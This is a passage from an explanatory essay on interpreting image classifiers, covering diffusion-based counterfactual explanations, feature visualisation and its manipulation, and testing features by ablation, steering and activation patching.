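2. Use the diffusion model to estimate what the clean picture looks like, and give this estimate $\hat{x}_0$ to the classifier, which may never have seen noisy pictures in training.
3. Compute the gradient of the classifier's log probability for "leopard" with respect to the noisy picture $x_t$.
4. Remove a little noise, and shift the average result of this step along the gradient:

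$$\mu_t = \mu_\theta(x_t,t) + s\,\Sigma_\theta(x_t,t)\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p_\phi(\text{leopard} \mid \hat{x}_0)$$

5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no noise is left, then check which label the classifier gives the finished picture.

In step 4, $\mu_\theta$ is the average that the diffusion model would use without guidance, $\Sigma_\theta$ is the spread of its samples, and $s$ sets the strength of the guidance.

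DVCE also uses an adversarially trained helper network. The method projects the helper's gradient onto a cone of 30° around the classifier's gradient, then uses the result in place of the classifier's gradient. In a high-dimensional space, the two gradients may be nearly perpendicular, and the projected gradient then lies at the edge of the cone. Its component along the classifier's gradient is cos 30° = 87% of its length, and its component at right angles is sin 30° = 50%. The perpendicular component comes from the helper, and it may be the only part that produces a change people can see.

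### A classifier that knows nothing

Väth and colleagues tested this with an AlexNet whose weights were random. They compared it with six trained classifiers, using 50 photographs from each of six classes and a similar target for each class, such as "leopard" for cheetahs. The random network has learned nothing about leopards, so its counterfactual images shouldn't contain any. They recorded how often each classifier gave the target label to its own edited pictures, and how often other trained networks gave those pictures the same label. The last two columns below are calculated from the changes they report when they removed the helper.

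| Classifier to explain | Its own label is the target, with helper | Others' label is the target, with helper | Its own label is the target, no helper | Others' label is the target, no helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 84% | 66–76% | 84% | 65–76% |
| AlexNet | 99% | 32–43% | 98% | 3–10% |
| UNet, trained on noisy pictures | 99% | 36–57% | 95% | 5–30% |
| ConvNeXt | 95% | 28–54% | 83% | 1–20% |
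| Swin | 90% | 30–64% | 71% | 1–28% |
| SimCLR | 45% | 7–20% | 57% | 1–3% |
| Random AlexNet | 0% | 14–23% | 0% | 0–4% |

Other networks recognised the target class in 14% to 23% of the pictures made for the random network with the helper, and in almost none of those made without it. The helper had added leopards to pictures that were supposed to explain a network that could not recognise them.

Väth and colleagues recommend discarding every picture to which the classifier doesn't give the target label. This would remove all of the random network's pictures, but it wouldn't solve the problem for the trained AlexNet. Removing the helper barely changed how often AlexNet's label switched to the target (from about 99% to 98%), but it reduced agreement from other networks from 32–43% to 3–10%. Whatever made the pictures recognisable to other networks was therefore mostly unnecessary for changing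 AlexNet's label. Someone looking at the pictures made with the helper would probably mistake the helper's features for AlexNet's.

The results are less worrying for the diffusion model. When the random network guided it without a helper, it hardly ever produced the target class, so the procedure alone doesn't make it draw a leopard. The diffusion model could still exaggerate a weak but real signal from a trained classifier. The adversarially trained network was itself the helper, so it needed no other, and other networks usually also assigned the target class to the pictures its gradients produced.

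Väth and colleagues call these other networks an inexpensive but imperfect substitute for people. Networks can respond to the same faint patterns that people don't see, so some of their agreement may be unrelated to visible leopards. The helper network was also one of the judges, although the other judges show the same drop without it.

Väth and colleagues think the low agreement shows that most of these classifiers rely on features that don't really matter for the class, rather than that the method failed. In their view, it should make people trust the classifiers less. I think they are right about the pictures made without the helper. An unconvincing picture that AlexNet still classifies as a leopard is better evidence about AlexNet than a convincing one that another network helped to draw.

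They also tried targets less similar to the original, and the method did much worse. For ConvNeXt, its success rate fell by an average of 23 percentage points. It isn't clear what the smallest change that turns an image of a cheetah into one of guacamole would look like.

### How a generator adds changes of its own

Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, introduce a simpler method called Counterfactual Attacks. It finds a latent code $z$ for which the generator $G$ approximately reproduces the original picture. It then raises the classifier's score $f$ by repeating

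$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\,\nabla_z f(G(z))$$

until the score reaches a chosen value, where $\eta$ sets the step size. There is no penalty for distance, because the search starts at the original and follows a path through pictures that the generator can make.

The formula also shows how the generator influences the explanation. Let $J$ be the table of derivatives of every pixel with respect to every number in the latent code. By the chain rule, a small step changes the picture by approximately

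$$\eta\,JJ^{\top}\,\nabla_x f.$$

A direct attack on the pixels would move the image along $\nabla_x f$, which depends only on the classifier. Here the image moves along $JJ^{\top}\nabla_x f$ instead, where $JJ^{\top}$ depends only on the generator.

For example, let us describe a face by two numbers, the whiteness of the hair and the depth of the wrinkles, and suppose that an age classifier uses only wrinkles. Its gradient is then (0, 1). Suppose also that the generator has a single latent number, and that raising it by 1 raises whiteness by 2 and wrinkles by 1, because the two went together in its training photographs. Then $J = (2, 1)^{\top}$ and

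$$JJ^{\top}\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The edit changes the hair twice as much as the wrinkles, although the classifier does not use hair. This is another form of Freiesleben's problem of superfluous change. A real generator has many latent numbers and could separate the two properties better, but only if it learned to do so in training.

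Goldwasser and Hooker first tried their method on handwritten digits, with a classifier that was 97% accurate and a generator with 64 latent numbers. The network had misclassified a 6 as a 0, and the search corrected the label by lengthening the stroke at the top left. The search also turned a 4 into a 9 by curling and extending the left prong. Both explanations are plausible, and the intermediate pictures are easy to follow.

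They then trained the generator StyleGAN3 on CelebA, a collection of over 200,000 photographs of celebrities, and explained four classifiers that judge whether a person looks young, attractive, male or smiling. The classifiers were 80% to 91% accurate. To describe the edits in words, they trained simple models $g_a$ to recognise attributes such as lipstick or wavy hair, and scored each attribute by how much it changed:

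$$\phi_a(x,x') = \frac{g_a(x') - g_a(x)}{\text{range of attribute } a}$$

Makeup, lipstick and arched eyebrows ranked among the main signs of youth, attractiveness and femininity when scores were averaged over 100 edited faces per classifier. The classifiers may well use makeup as a sign of youth. But the generator learned from the same celebrity photographs, and might add makeup whenever the search smooths the skin. The scores can't distinguish these explanations because they measure what changed in the picture without showing which changes affected the classifier's answer.

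Goldwasser and Hooker aimed for an easy-to-use method and didn't compare it with a wide range of others. They acknowledge that the explanations are only as good as the generator. For some photographs, the reconstruction altered the eyes, hair or profile before the search began. In another case, an edit that changed the perceived gender also visibly shortened the hair, but the attribute scores didn't reflect this because hair length wasn't one of the attributes measured.

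We could expose the generator's contribution by repeating the search with a different generator and seeing which changes remain. *GRAIL* (2026) swaps generators in this way for explanations of time series. It reports that a more powerful generator can raise an explanation's measured faithfulness while blurring the difference between realistic and unrealistic edits, and the measurement is meaningful because of that difference. The generator's uncertainty estimates were also poor on the data where the explanations scored best. A good faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that the generator models the data well, and the same caution probably applies to images.

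### Should the edit leave shortcuts alone?

Qiao and colleagues try to prevent superfluous changes with a method called CECAS. They divide what the classifier computes into causal factors, which determine the true label, and spurious ones, which merely accompany it. An additional network learns this division from the classifier's internal activity, on the assumption that the two kinds are independent. Each step of the attack then follows

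$$x_{\tau+1} = \Pi\Big(x_\tau - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x_\tau),y') + \nabla_x L_S\big)\Big),$$

where $L$ falls as the classifier becomes more confident in the target label $y'$, $L_S$ rises as the spurious factors change, and $\Pi$ keeps the total change within a limit. A diffusion model removes noise before each picture reaches the classifier. Finally, the method restores regions that didn't need to change and blends them with the edited ones.

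Qiao and colleagues compared CECAS with DiME and ACE, another diffusion-based method. The table shows how often each method changed the classifier's answer.

| Pictures | DiME | ACE | CECAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, smiling or not | 90.0% | 77.5% | 97.9% |
| Faces, young or old | 94.6% | 63.5% | 96.2% |
| Sorrel horse or zebra | – | 76.7% | 93.3% |
| Cougar or cheetah | – | 76.7% | 100% |
| Persian or Egyptian cat | – | 80.0% | 83.3% |

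CECAS also made smaller and more realistic changes on most measures. For the smiling faces, its images had a perceptual distance of 0.033 from the originals, compared with 0.035 for ACE and 0.169 for DiME. When GPT-4o rated the pictures for validity, sparsity, closeness and realism, CECAS scored highest on seven of eight sets.

None of these measures shows whether the edit reveals what the classifier uses. Qiao and colleagues admit that the classifier may rely on the spurious factors, but they hold them fixed because changing them often wouldn't give a meaningful or useful explanation. In their example, changing a road sign's shape to alter a "stop" decision tells us less than changing its content. I disagree, at least if the purpose is to understand the network, because engineers need to know if a car stops at anything octagonal.

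The CECAS experiment suggests that this problem is real. The method succeeded less often as the penalty on spurious factors increased, and the researchers conclude that shortcuts had driven many of the earlier successes. If so, the classifier uses shortcuts that the stricter method leaves out of its explanation. CECAS looks for changes that are causal in the world, which may help someone who wants a different outcome, but a network's decision can also depend on a spurious factor such as a pond.

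The same ambiguity affects one of their criticisms of ACE. When ACE made women look older, it sometimes added dark patches to their chins. Qiao and colleagues treat the patches as an error caused by a correlation between beards and age among the men. But if the age classifier has learned the same correlation, the patches accurately reveal a flaw in the classifier. We could test this by adding similar patches to other faces by hand and checking whether the classifier's age estimates rise.

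### Checking edits on the real classifier

In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) look for such shortcuts with a method called DiDAE. It uses a large pretrained image encoder and a dictionary of directions in the encoder's feature space, each ideally corresponding to one recognisable thing. DiDAE shifts the encoder's features for a picture along one direction, staying within the range found in real pictures, and a diffusion model turns the result back into a picture.

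The method then counts an edit in favour of a direction only if the real classifier changes its classification of the finished picture and the encoder's output confirms that the chosen component moved the intended way. This is considerably better than naming a direction after the pictures that score highest on it, which doesn't show whether the classifier uses that direction.

In one experiment, a classifier distinguished freight cars from passenger cars. The directions that most often changed its answer included graffiti, a shortcut that earlier researchers had found, and rail tracks, which had 40 successful edits. The edited pictures also showed that some of the directions' automatic names were inaccurate. The direction named "tracks" represented a central view down a receding track, and one named "bin" changed the body of the car.

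Bender and colleagues also tested several methods on shortcuts they had planted. In one artificial dataset, a classifier judged the brightness of a square, but in 98% of the training pictures the brightness of the background also predicted the answer. Each method produced counterfactual images for this classifier. A teacher, here another classifier trained without the shortcut, picked out the images in which only the shortcut had changed, and the researchers added these to the training data with their original labels. If the images had exposed the shortcut, the retrained classifier should do better on pictures where the background no longer predicts the answer.

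Gain measures the improvement and appears to be the percentage of remaining errors that retraining removes. SCE, an older gradient-based method, achieved a Gain of 90.6%, compared with 77.0% for DiDAE, 69.1% for DiME, 38.8% for ACE and 0% for a method that makes only one kind of edit per classifier. DiDAE was far faster than SCE, at about 48 pictures per second compared with 0.02. On the railway pictures, retraining with the "tracks" edits raised accuracy, averaged over groups with and without tracks, from 96.4% to 97.2%, a Gain of 21.6%.

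This is better evidence than realism or the number of changed labels, because the final test uses pictures that no generator has altered. It doesn't completely answer the objection about generators, though, because adding pictures with varied backgrounds and correct labels could weaken a shortcut even if something else in those pictures had changed the classifier's answer. DiDAE checks that the intended component moved, but doesn't guarantee that nothing else did. The encoder and classifier can also be different networks, as they were in the railway experiment, so a direction in the encoder may correspond to several features in the classifier.

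### From the picture to the features inside

If a network changes its answer on an edited picture, some difference between the two pictures caused the change, but it may not be the visible one. Faint traces left by the generator or the search could also be responsible. Passing the original through the generator unedited is a useful control because it shows whether reconstruction alone changes the answer.

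Suppose the picture passes this control, and we have good reason to think that adding a beak, and nothing else, changed the label from "no bird" to "bird". We then know that the network responds to beaks, at least in pictures like this one, but not which feature is responsible. In the imaginary classifier with four features, adding a beak raises both the beak feature and the idle beak feature, which later layers ignore, and we can't tell from the label change which of the two caused it.

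## What pictures of internal features can show

In feature visualisation, a researcher computes an image that either strongly activates one feature or reproduces a whole activity pattern. If the image for a unit shows a beak, that might suggest the unit detects beaks. Kim, Lee and Ro use such images to argue that their causal features have meaning.

### Two ways to compute a picture

The first procedure is activation maximisation. Let $f(x)$ be the feature's value on image $x$. The search starts from random noise and keeps changing the pixels so as to approach

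$$x^* = \arg\max_x\; \big(f(x) - \lambda R(x)\big),$$

where $R$ is a penalty on images that look unnatural and $\lambda$ sets its strength. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert mostly maximise a channel, which is the output of one filter at all positions of the grid.

Computed pictures arguably have an advantage over the photographs that activate a unit most strongly, because they separate what causes the response from what merely accompanies the cause. In photographs, a dog's eyes nearly always appear with a dog's face, so the photographs can't show whether a unit needs the whole face. A computed picture could show the eyes alone if they are all the unit needs.

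A single computed picture can still mislead. For one unit, the search produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. Olah and his co-authors then computed several pictures at once and penalised them for resembling each other. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, but all had the texture of fur. The photographs that activated the unit most fit this pattern, including one of a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture. For another unit, the search produced cats, foxes and cars.

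The second procedure is inversion. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, take the activity pattern $\Phi_0$ that a photograph produces at some layer and look for an image that produces nearly the same pattern. Apart from a scaling factor, they minimise

$$\frac{\|\Phi(x)-\Phi_0\|_2^2}{\|\Phi_0\|_2^2} + \lambda_\alpha R_\alpha(x) + \lambda_V R_V(x).$$

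The first term measures the mismatch between the patterns. $R_\alpha$ keeps pixel values from becoming extreme, and $R_V$ discourages differences between neighbouring pixels.

When every layer of a close copy of AlexNet was inverted, the convolutional layers, which come first, produced recognisable photographs that became fuzzier with depth. The later layers of 4,096 units produced similar parts in a different arrangement. A photograph of a flamingo became several flamingos, or pieces of them, at different positions and sizes. The network responds to these images in almost the same way as to the original, so its late layers must have discarded much of the information about where things are and how many there are.

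Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to reconstruct images from a classifier's features. It could recover colours and rough contours even from the predicted class probabilities. This shows that the probabilities carry information about colour, but not that the classifier uses it. The second network may also fill in missing details from what it has learned about photographs in general.

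### What the penalties do

Mahendran and Vedaldi's second penalty is

$$R_V(x) = \sum_{i,j}\Big((x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2\Big)^{\beta/2},$$

with $\beta = 2$ in their main experiments. To see its effect, consider a single row of 100 pixels that brightens evenly from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Each of the 99 steps is 1/99, so the row costs 99 × (1/99)² ≈ 0.01. A row that alternates between 0.45 and 0.55 costs 99 × 0.1² = 0.99, almost a hundred times as much, although its contrast is only a tenth as large. The penalty is therefore very good at removing faint, fine-grained noise. But a single sharp edge between black and white costs 1, so it also blurs real outlines, and Mahendran and Vedaldi's pictures do look washed out.

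A stronger penalty makes the pictures easier to recognise, but it also makes them match the activity pattern less closely. For the network's last layer, the average mismatch was 5.3% of the typical distance between the patterns of two different photographs with the weakest penalty reported, and 8.5% with one a hundred times as strong. The researchers used the strong penalty for the late layers because they wanted pictures that people could interpret. When they lowered it considerably, the inversions remained very accurate but barely resembled natural images.

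Without a penalty, activation maximisation is nearly the same computation as an adversarial attack. Both follow a gradient with respect to the pixels, but activation maximisation raises a feature's value, while the attack raises the loss. Applied to the earlier grey picture, for example, activation maximisation would produce an image that looks like static.

Olah and colleagues also find that unpenalised pictures fill up with noise, which they think is closely related to adversarial examples. They trace part of the noise to layers that shrink the grid, because computing a gradient backwards through such a layer produces a checkerboard much like the one Buckner describes in generated pictures. The network's design therefore helps explain the pattern, but the unit really does respond to it.

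Researchers have three main ways to get rid of the noise:

- They penalise or blur fine detail.
- They shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each step. Moving the alternating row above by one pixel swaps its light and dark pixels, which may cancel its effect on the unit, whereas a beak that moves by one pixel is still a beak.
- They search only among the pictures that a generative model can produce. This gives the most realistic results, but as with counterfactual images, it's hard to tell what came from the generator.

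Olah and colleagues arrange these methods by how strongly they restrict the image. The scale runs from no restriction, which produces adversarial examples, to simply choosing photographs from the dataset, with their misleading correlations. Useful pictures fall between these extremes and depend partly on what the researcher has decided a picture should look like.

### Pictures from adversarially trained networks

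In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) found a way to get recognisable pictures without any penalty. They compared a normally trained ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one, mainly on nine broad ImageNet classes. They changed a photograph $x_1$ to bring its activity pattern in the second-to-last layer close to that of a different photograph $x_2$, using the same kind of search that Ilyas and colleagues had used to rebuild their training pictures.

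In the normally trained network, the search found an image with almost exactly the right activity pattern, but it still looked like $x_1$ to people. In the adversarially trained network, the image came to resemble $x_2$. This worked even when the search started from noise and when $x_2$ showed something from outside the training classes.

Activation maximisation showed a similar contrast. In the adversarially trained network, maximising a unit produced the same recognisable thing, such as stripes or red limbs, whatever the starting image. In the normally trained network, the results mostly resembled the starting image or showed abstract patterns.

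Adversarial training may have produced better features, or it may only have made it easier for a search to reach a recognisable image. Suppose an image contains an amount $s$ of beak shape and $n$ of some faint pattern, and that a feature computes $s + 5n$ after normal training and $s + 0.2n$ after adversarial training. The first feature's gradient is (1, 5), so each step along it adds five times as much of the faint pattern as of the beak. The second feature's gradient is (1, 0.2), so each step adds mostly beak shape.

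But we could also get the beak from the first feature. If we shrink the faint part of every step to 1/25 of its size, which is roughly what blurring the gradient does, the steps become (1, 0.2) here too. Olah and colleagues point out that transforming the gradient like this changes the path of the search but not the maxima. The two features would give the same picture even though one is 25 times as sensitive to the faint pattern.

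To tell them apart, we have to measure how they respond to the pattern without the beak. Engstrom and colleagues came close to this in an experiment that limited how far the search could move from the starting photograph. A small change was enough to get close to the target's activity pattern in the normally trained network, but the adversarially trained one required changes much larger than those used in training. In that network, visible traces of the target appeared even when the search had to stay near the starting photograph.

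This is good evidence that the features themselves differ, though not proof, because the search may have missed images that exist. Some of the difference is expected, since adversarial training penalises a network for reacting to small changes, but the effect also appears with changes much larger than those used in training.

They also show, for two randomly chosen units, that the test photographs with the highest activation contain the same thing as the computed picture. This makes it less likely that the pattern is an artifact of the search. But it does not help us tell whether the features are better or the search is smoother, because the top photographs for $s + 5n$ might also show beaks.

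Penalties don't seem to make a normally trained network's pictures as recognisable as those from an adversarially trained network. Engstrom and colleagues applied random shifts and rotations to a normally trained VGG16, and its pictures were still much less recognisable. An imperfect search is therefore probably not the whole explanation for the difference.

The features of adversarially trained networks are better in that faint noise affects them less. They are not necessarily the features people use. In Reznik and colleagues' experiment, such networks agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. Pictures of these features are also evidence only about the networks they come from, so a clear picture of a beak from an adversarially trained network is no evidence that the corresponding unit in an ordinary network responds to beaks.

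### What people learn from the pictures

If a picture shows what a unit responds to, someone who has seen it should be able to predict how the unit will respond to a new image. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this with InceptionV1. Participants saw reference images for a channel, which were either real photographs or pictures generated with the visualisation method of Olah and his co-authors. Usually nine of these activated the channel very strongly and nine very weakly. Participants then chose which of two new photographs also activated it strongly.

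In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82% of the time with computed pictures and 92% with photographs, where chance was 50%. Without any references, they did little better than chance. They were about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. The accuracy gap was larger in a second experiment with 23 people, who chose correctly 72% of the time with computed pictures and 91% with photographs. With only one strongly activating reference image, accuracy was roughly 65% for computed pictures and 73% for photographs.

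Experts did not do significantly better than lay people. Accuracy was also not significantly higher for channels the researchers had picked because their pictures looked easy to interpret.

The computed pictures clearly helped, but the task was fairly easy because the two new photographs came from opposite extremes of the channel's range. The task may also have favoured the photographic references, since a person can match one photograph of a dog to another without knowing whether the unit responds to the fur, the eyes or the lawn. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are meant to tell us how units behave on natural images. This is reasonable if we want to predict responses to ordinary photographs, but the task doesn't test the earlier claim by Olah and his co-authors that computed pictures help us separate causes from correlates.

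In a later experiment, reported in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took photographs that strongly activated a unit. They made two copies of each, placing a plain 90-by-90-pixel square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants chose the copy they thought still activated the unit more. The experiment had 323 online participants, and the main comparison used 50 of them for each kind of reference image.

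| Reference images | Correct answers (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Computed pictures | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture of both, or partly blurred photographs | 66–67% |
| No person: keep the main object visible | 63% |
| No person: cover the area with less variation | 63% |

Computed pictures improved accuracy by about seven percentage points, and photographs helped about as much. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants, so carelessness can't explain the low scores. Simple rules that ignore the unit reached 63% accuracy.

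Some of the difficulty must lie in the task or in the units, rather than in the pictures. In the partly blurred photographs, only the region that mattered most to the unit was sharp, so these references showed directly which part of the photograph mattered, yet they helped no more than the others. People did well on a unit that seemed to respond to yellow and black, for instance, but were close to chance on many others. Zimmermann and colleagues also note that a square of fixed size may not cover exactly the part that drives the unit. Still, they found no sign of the special causal insight that computed pictures are supposed to give.

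### Pictures that no longer match the feature

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that someone with access to a network can change its feature visualisations almost at will. They call a visualisation method unreliable if two units that behave differently can have the same picture. In one demonstration, they added components to InceptionV1 that made the visualisations of its output units show unrelated images, such as the *Mona Lisa*, while the units still responded normally to photographs. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another, they gave all 512 units in a layer of a ResNet-50 nearly identical pictures without changing the network's accuracy.

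A network can behave one way on photographs and another way on every image a visualisation search encounters, because the two kinds of image are very different. A small classifier could tell them apart 99.49% of the time.

Inspecting the network's structure could reveal added components. In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2025) obtained a similar effect by further training alone, which leaves the structure unchanged. In a ResNet-50, they made the picture for the "wolf spider" unit look more like a photograph of a Dalmatian with a tennis ball. The new picture had the dog's eyes, the spotted fur and the green of the ball, but not the photograph's layout. The network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 74.8%, and the unit still separated wolf spiders from other pictures almost perfectly. They also propose a defence that recovers what the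 unit actually responds to, and report that it works.

Most networks have not been modified like this, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unmodified InceptionV1. They computed a picture for each class and compared the activity it produced in every layer with the activity that photographs of the same class produced. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The computed pictures scored about 0 in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, where a computed "cat" was no more similar to photographs of cats than a photograph of an aeroplane or a pizza would be. Their scores rose only in the last third.

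Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images. Their result shows that the network processes these pictures in an unusual way to reach a high class score. But it applies to pictures computed for the last layer. Borowski and colleagues' participants could predict the responses of intermediate channels well above chance, so pictures of those channels must carry some information about how they respond to photographs. Geirhos and colleagues accept that feature visualisations are useful for exploring a network, but recommend against using them to confirm a hypothesis.

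### What a maximum leaves out

Geirhos and colleagues also ask what we could conclude from a perfect search. Suppose we know the image $x_{\max}$ on which a unit is most active, the image $x_{\min}$ on which it is least active, and both values. We want to predict the unit's value on some other image. If we always guess the midpoint of the range, we are never wrong by more than

$$\frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}.$$

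They prove that no method can guarantee anything better without knowing more about the function. This holds even if we know that the function is a neural network trained in the usual way to minimise its errors.

Two imaginary units whose values range from 0 to 1 illustrate why. One is 0 everywhere except very close to $x_{\max}$, where it rises to 1. The other is 1 everywhere except very close to $x_{\min}$, where it falls to 0. Both have the same two pictures, but on an ordinary photograph the first gives 0 and the second gives 1. Any guess based on the pictures alone will therefore be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

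Even a weighted sum causes trouble. Let $b$ be the amount of beak and $p$ the amount of plumage in an image, each between 0 and 1, and let a unit compute

$$f = wb + (1-w)p, \qquad 0 < w < 1.$$

The unit's value is highest at $b = p = 1$ and lowest at $b = p = 0$ for every $w$, so the pictures are always the same. But on an image with a beak and no plumage, the unit's value is $w$, which could be 0.9 or 0.1. Someone who sees a beak and plumage in the computed picture can't tell which of them the unit mostly depends on.

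These are worst-case results, so they don't show that trained networks usually contain units as odd as the first two. Researchers also usually have more than two pictures, such as photographs that activate the unit most strongly, photographs that activate it moderately, and several different computed pictures. But the theorem means they need this additional information, or some knowledge of the network's structure, before they can base a prediction on a picture.

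### Features that respond to absence

Hesse and colleagues describe units in real classifiers that encode the absence of a concept. An image that maximizes such a unit's activation can miss this. Suppose one unit computes $\max(0, c)$ and another computes $\max(0, c - l)$, where $c$ measures how much an image looks like a Border Collie and $l$ how much it looks like a Leonberger, another breed of dog. Searching for the image that maximizes each unit produces a Border Collie in both cases. The second image contains no Leonberger, so it doesn't show that a Leonberger would switch the second unit off.

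Hesse and colleagues therefore recommend also searching for the image with the lowest activation. The search has to use the value before the unit replaces negative numbers with zero, because after that step an image that suppresses the unit looks the same as one that has no effect.

They tested this on networks trained on ImageNet. For each channel in a late layer, they took the 100 photographs that activated it most and pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner. In VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch, and 0.94 with patches that had produced the lowest activation. In a ResNet-50, the corresponding values were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03. The random patches are an important control because they make the photographs look equally unnatural but have little effect on activation.

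In several of the channels examined, the suppressing patches came from classes similar to the one the channel supported. A network might use such channels to rule out closely related breeds, but this part of the evidence consists of selected examples.

A correction that overlooks absences can also leave a shortcut in place. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures of skin lesions in which only the benign lesions, and all of them, had a coloured patch next to them. A standard correction trained the network not to treat the patch as a sign that a lesion was benign. But when they put patches next to malignant lesions instead, the corrected network recognised only 17% of those lesions, apparently because it still treated the lack of a patch as a sign of malignancy. Correcting for this as well raised the figure to 43%.

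### From a picture to a hypothesis

A recognisable picture is a good reason to suspect that a unit responds to what the picture shows. If a unit's picture contains a beak, we can collect photographs with and without beaks, cover or add beaks, and check whether the unit's value changes as expected. It is more credible that the unit responds to beaks if different penalties and starting images lead to the same picture, and if the photographs that give the unit its highest values also show beaks.

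However, even a reliable picture couldn't show what the network uses the unit for. The search that produces the picture runs the network only as far as that unit, so later weights don't affect the result. In the imaginary bird classifier, the beak feature and the idle beak feature could therefore have identical pictures, although only the beak feature affects the label.

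## What changing a feature inside the network can show

Researchers can test whether a network uses a beak feature by changing the feature partway through the computation and checking whether the label changes. The picture stays the same, so an image generator can't have added anything to it. But the altered activity pattern may be one that no picture would produce, in which case the network's response may reveal little about how it classifies ordinary pictures.

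### Removing, steering and swapping

Let $h$ be the activity pattern and $v$ a direction of length 1, so that the feature's value is $\langle h, v\rangle$. Removal, or ablation, sets this value to zero and leaves everything perpendicular to $v$ alone:

$$h' = h - \langle h, v\rangle\, v$$

Steering adds a chosen amount $\alpha$ of the direction:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Swapping, which researchers call activation patching or an interchange intervention, gives the feature the value it has on a different picture. To swap the value from picture $A$ into the run on picture $B$, we compute

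$$h_B' = h_B + \big(\langle h_A, v\rangle - \langle h_B, v\rangle\big)\, v.$$

For example, suppose a beak feature has a value of 0.9 on a photograph of a robin and 0.1 on a photograph of a bus. When the network processes the bus photograph, removing the feature sets its value to 0, steering by 0.5 raises it to 0.6, and swapping in the robin's value raises it to 0.9.

Removing a feature can fail to show that the network uses it. If a later unit computes $\max(b, c)$ from two beak features that always have the same value, removing just one of them changes nothing. The result of steering depends on the size of the push, $\alpha$, and a very large push in almost any direction that later layers use will probably change the label. Swapping can also mislead, although it looks safer because the new value comes from a real picture.

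### Removing units from a scene classifier

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) removed units, or filters, from the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 that classifies photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as "ski resort" and "bedroom". The layer has 512 units.

They began by naming the units. For each unit, they marked the image positions where its activation was in the top 1%, and a separate network marked where each of 1,825 concepts appeared. They then measured the overlap:

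$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area that both mark}}{\text{area that at least one marks}}$$

They accepted a name if the overlap was at least 4%. This is stricter than it sounds, because a unit's marked area always covers 1% of all positions. If aeroplanes covered 0.1% of positions, even a unit that marked every aeroplane would score at most 10%. Unit 150 scored 9.0% for aeroplanes, although the training labels did not include their locations. On ImageNet photographs not used to train the network, a simple threshold on this unit separated aeroplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%.

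Bau and colleagues tested what the units do by setting their outputs to zero without retraining the network. They ranked units by how much removing each one alone worsened the network's recognition of a scene in the training pictures, then removed groups of units and measured the effect on other pictures. The four most important units for "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units left in the layer | "Ski resort" or not (chance 50%) | All 365 scenes (chance 0.27%) |
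|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the 4 most important for "ski resort" | 64.0% | – |
| All except the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The other scenes followed the same pattern. Removing a scene's 20 most important units reduced accuracy on that scene to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 percentage points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) had already found that removing one unit hardly affects overall accuracy but considerably reduces accuracy on some classes. A researcher who looked only at overall accuracy could therefore wrongly conclude that an important unit has no effect.

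This is strong evidence that the 20 units are causal in the network. General damage to the layer can't explain the drop, because accuracy on all scenes together fell by less than a percentage point. The evidence that the network uses one of them *as a snow detector* is weaker. Removing the units shows that they have an effect, but the name "snow" is based on correlation, and Bau and colleagues chose the units for their effect, not for their names. However, they found that units important to many classes matched human concepts better than units important to one class or none.

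Adversarial attacks also change the activity of these units. When an attack changed the label of a ski resort picture to "bedroom", the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, and units for beds, heads and sofas became more active in places where there were none. Across 1,000 attacked pictures, the units that changed most were those important to the original class or the target class. So a unit can play a large part in a network's ordinary decisions and still respond to noise, as neuron 147 did. Removing the unit doesn't show whether that response is an error.

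Bau and colleagues also changed units inside an image generator that draws churches. When they set 20 "door" units to a high value, the generator drew a door on a building but almost never in a tree or the sky, so here too the effect depended on the background.

### Sparse autoencoders

Single units are often polysemantic, so researchers would like to find directions that each correspond to one recognisable thing. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to do this. It rewrites an activity pattern as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, applied one to vision transformers, networks that cut a picture into patches and compute an activity pattern for each patch. Their autoencoder computes

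$$f = \max\big(0,\; W_{enc}(h - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{dec}f + b_{dec},$$
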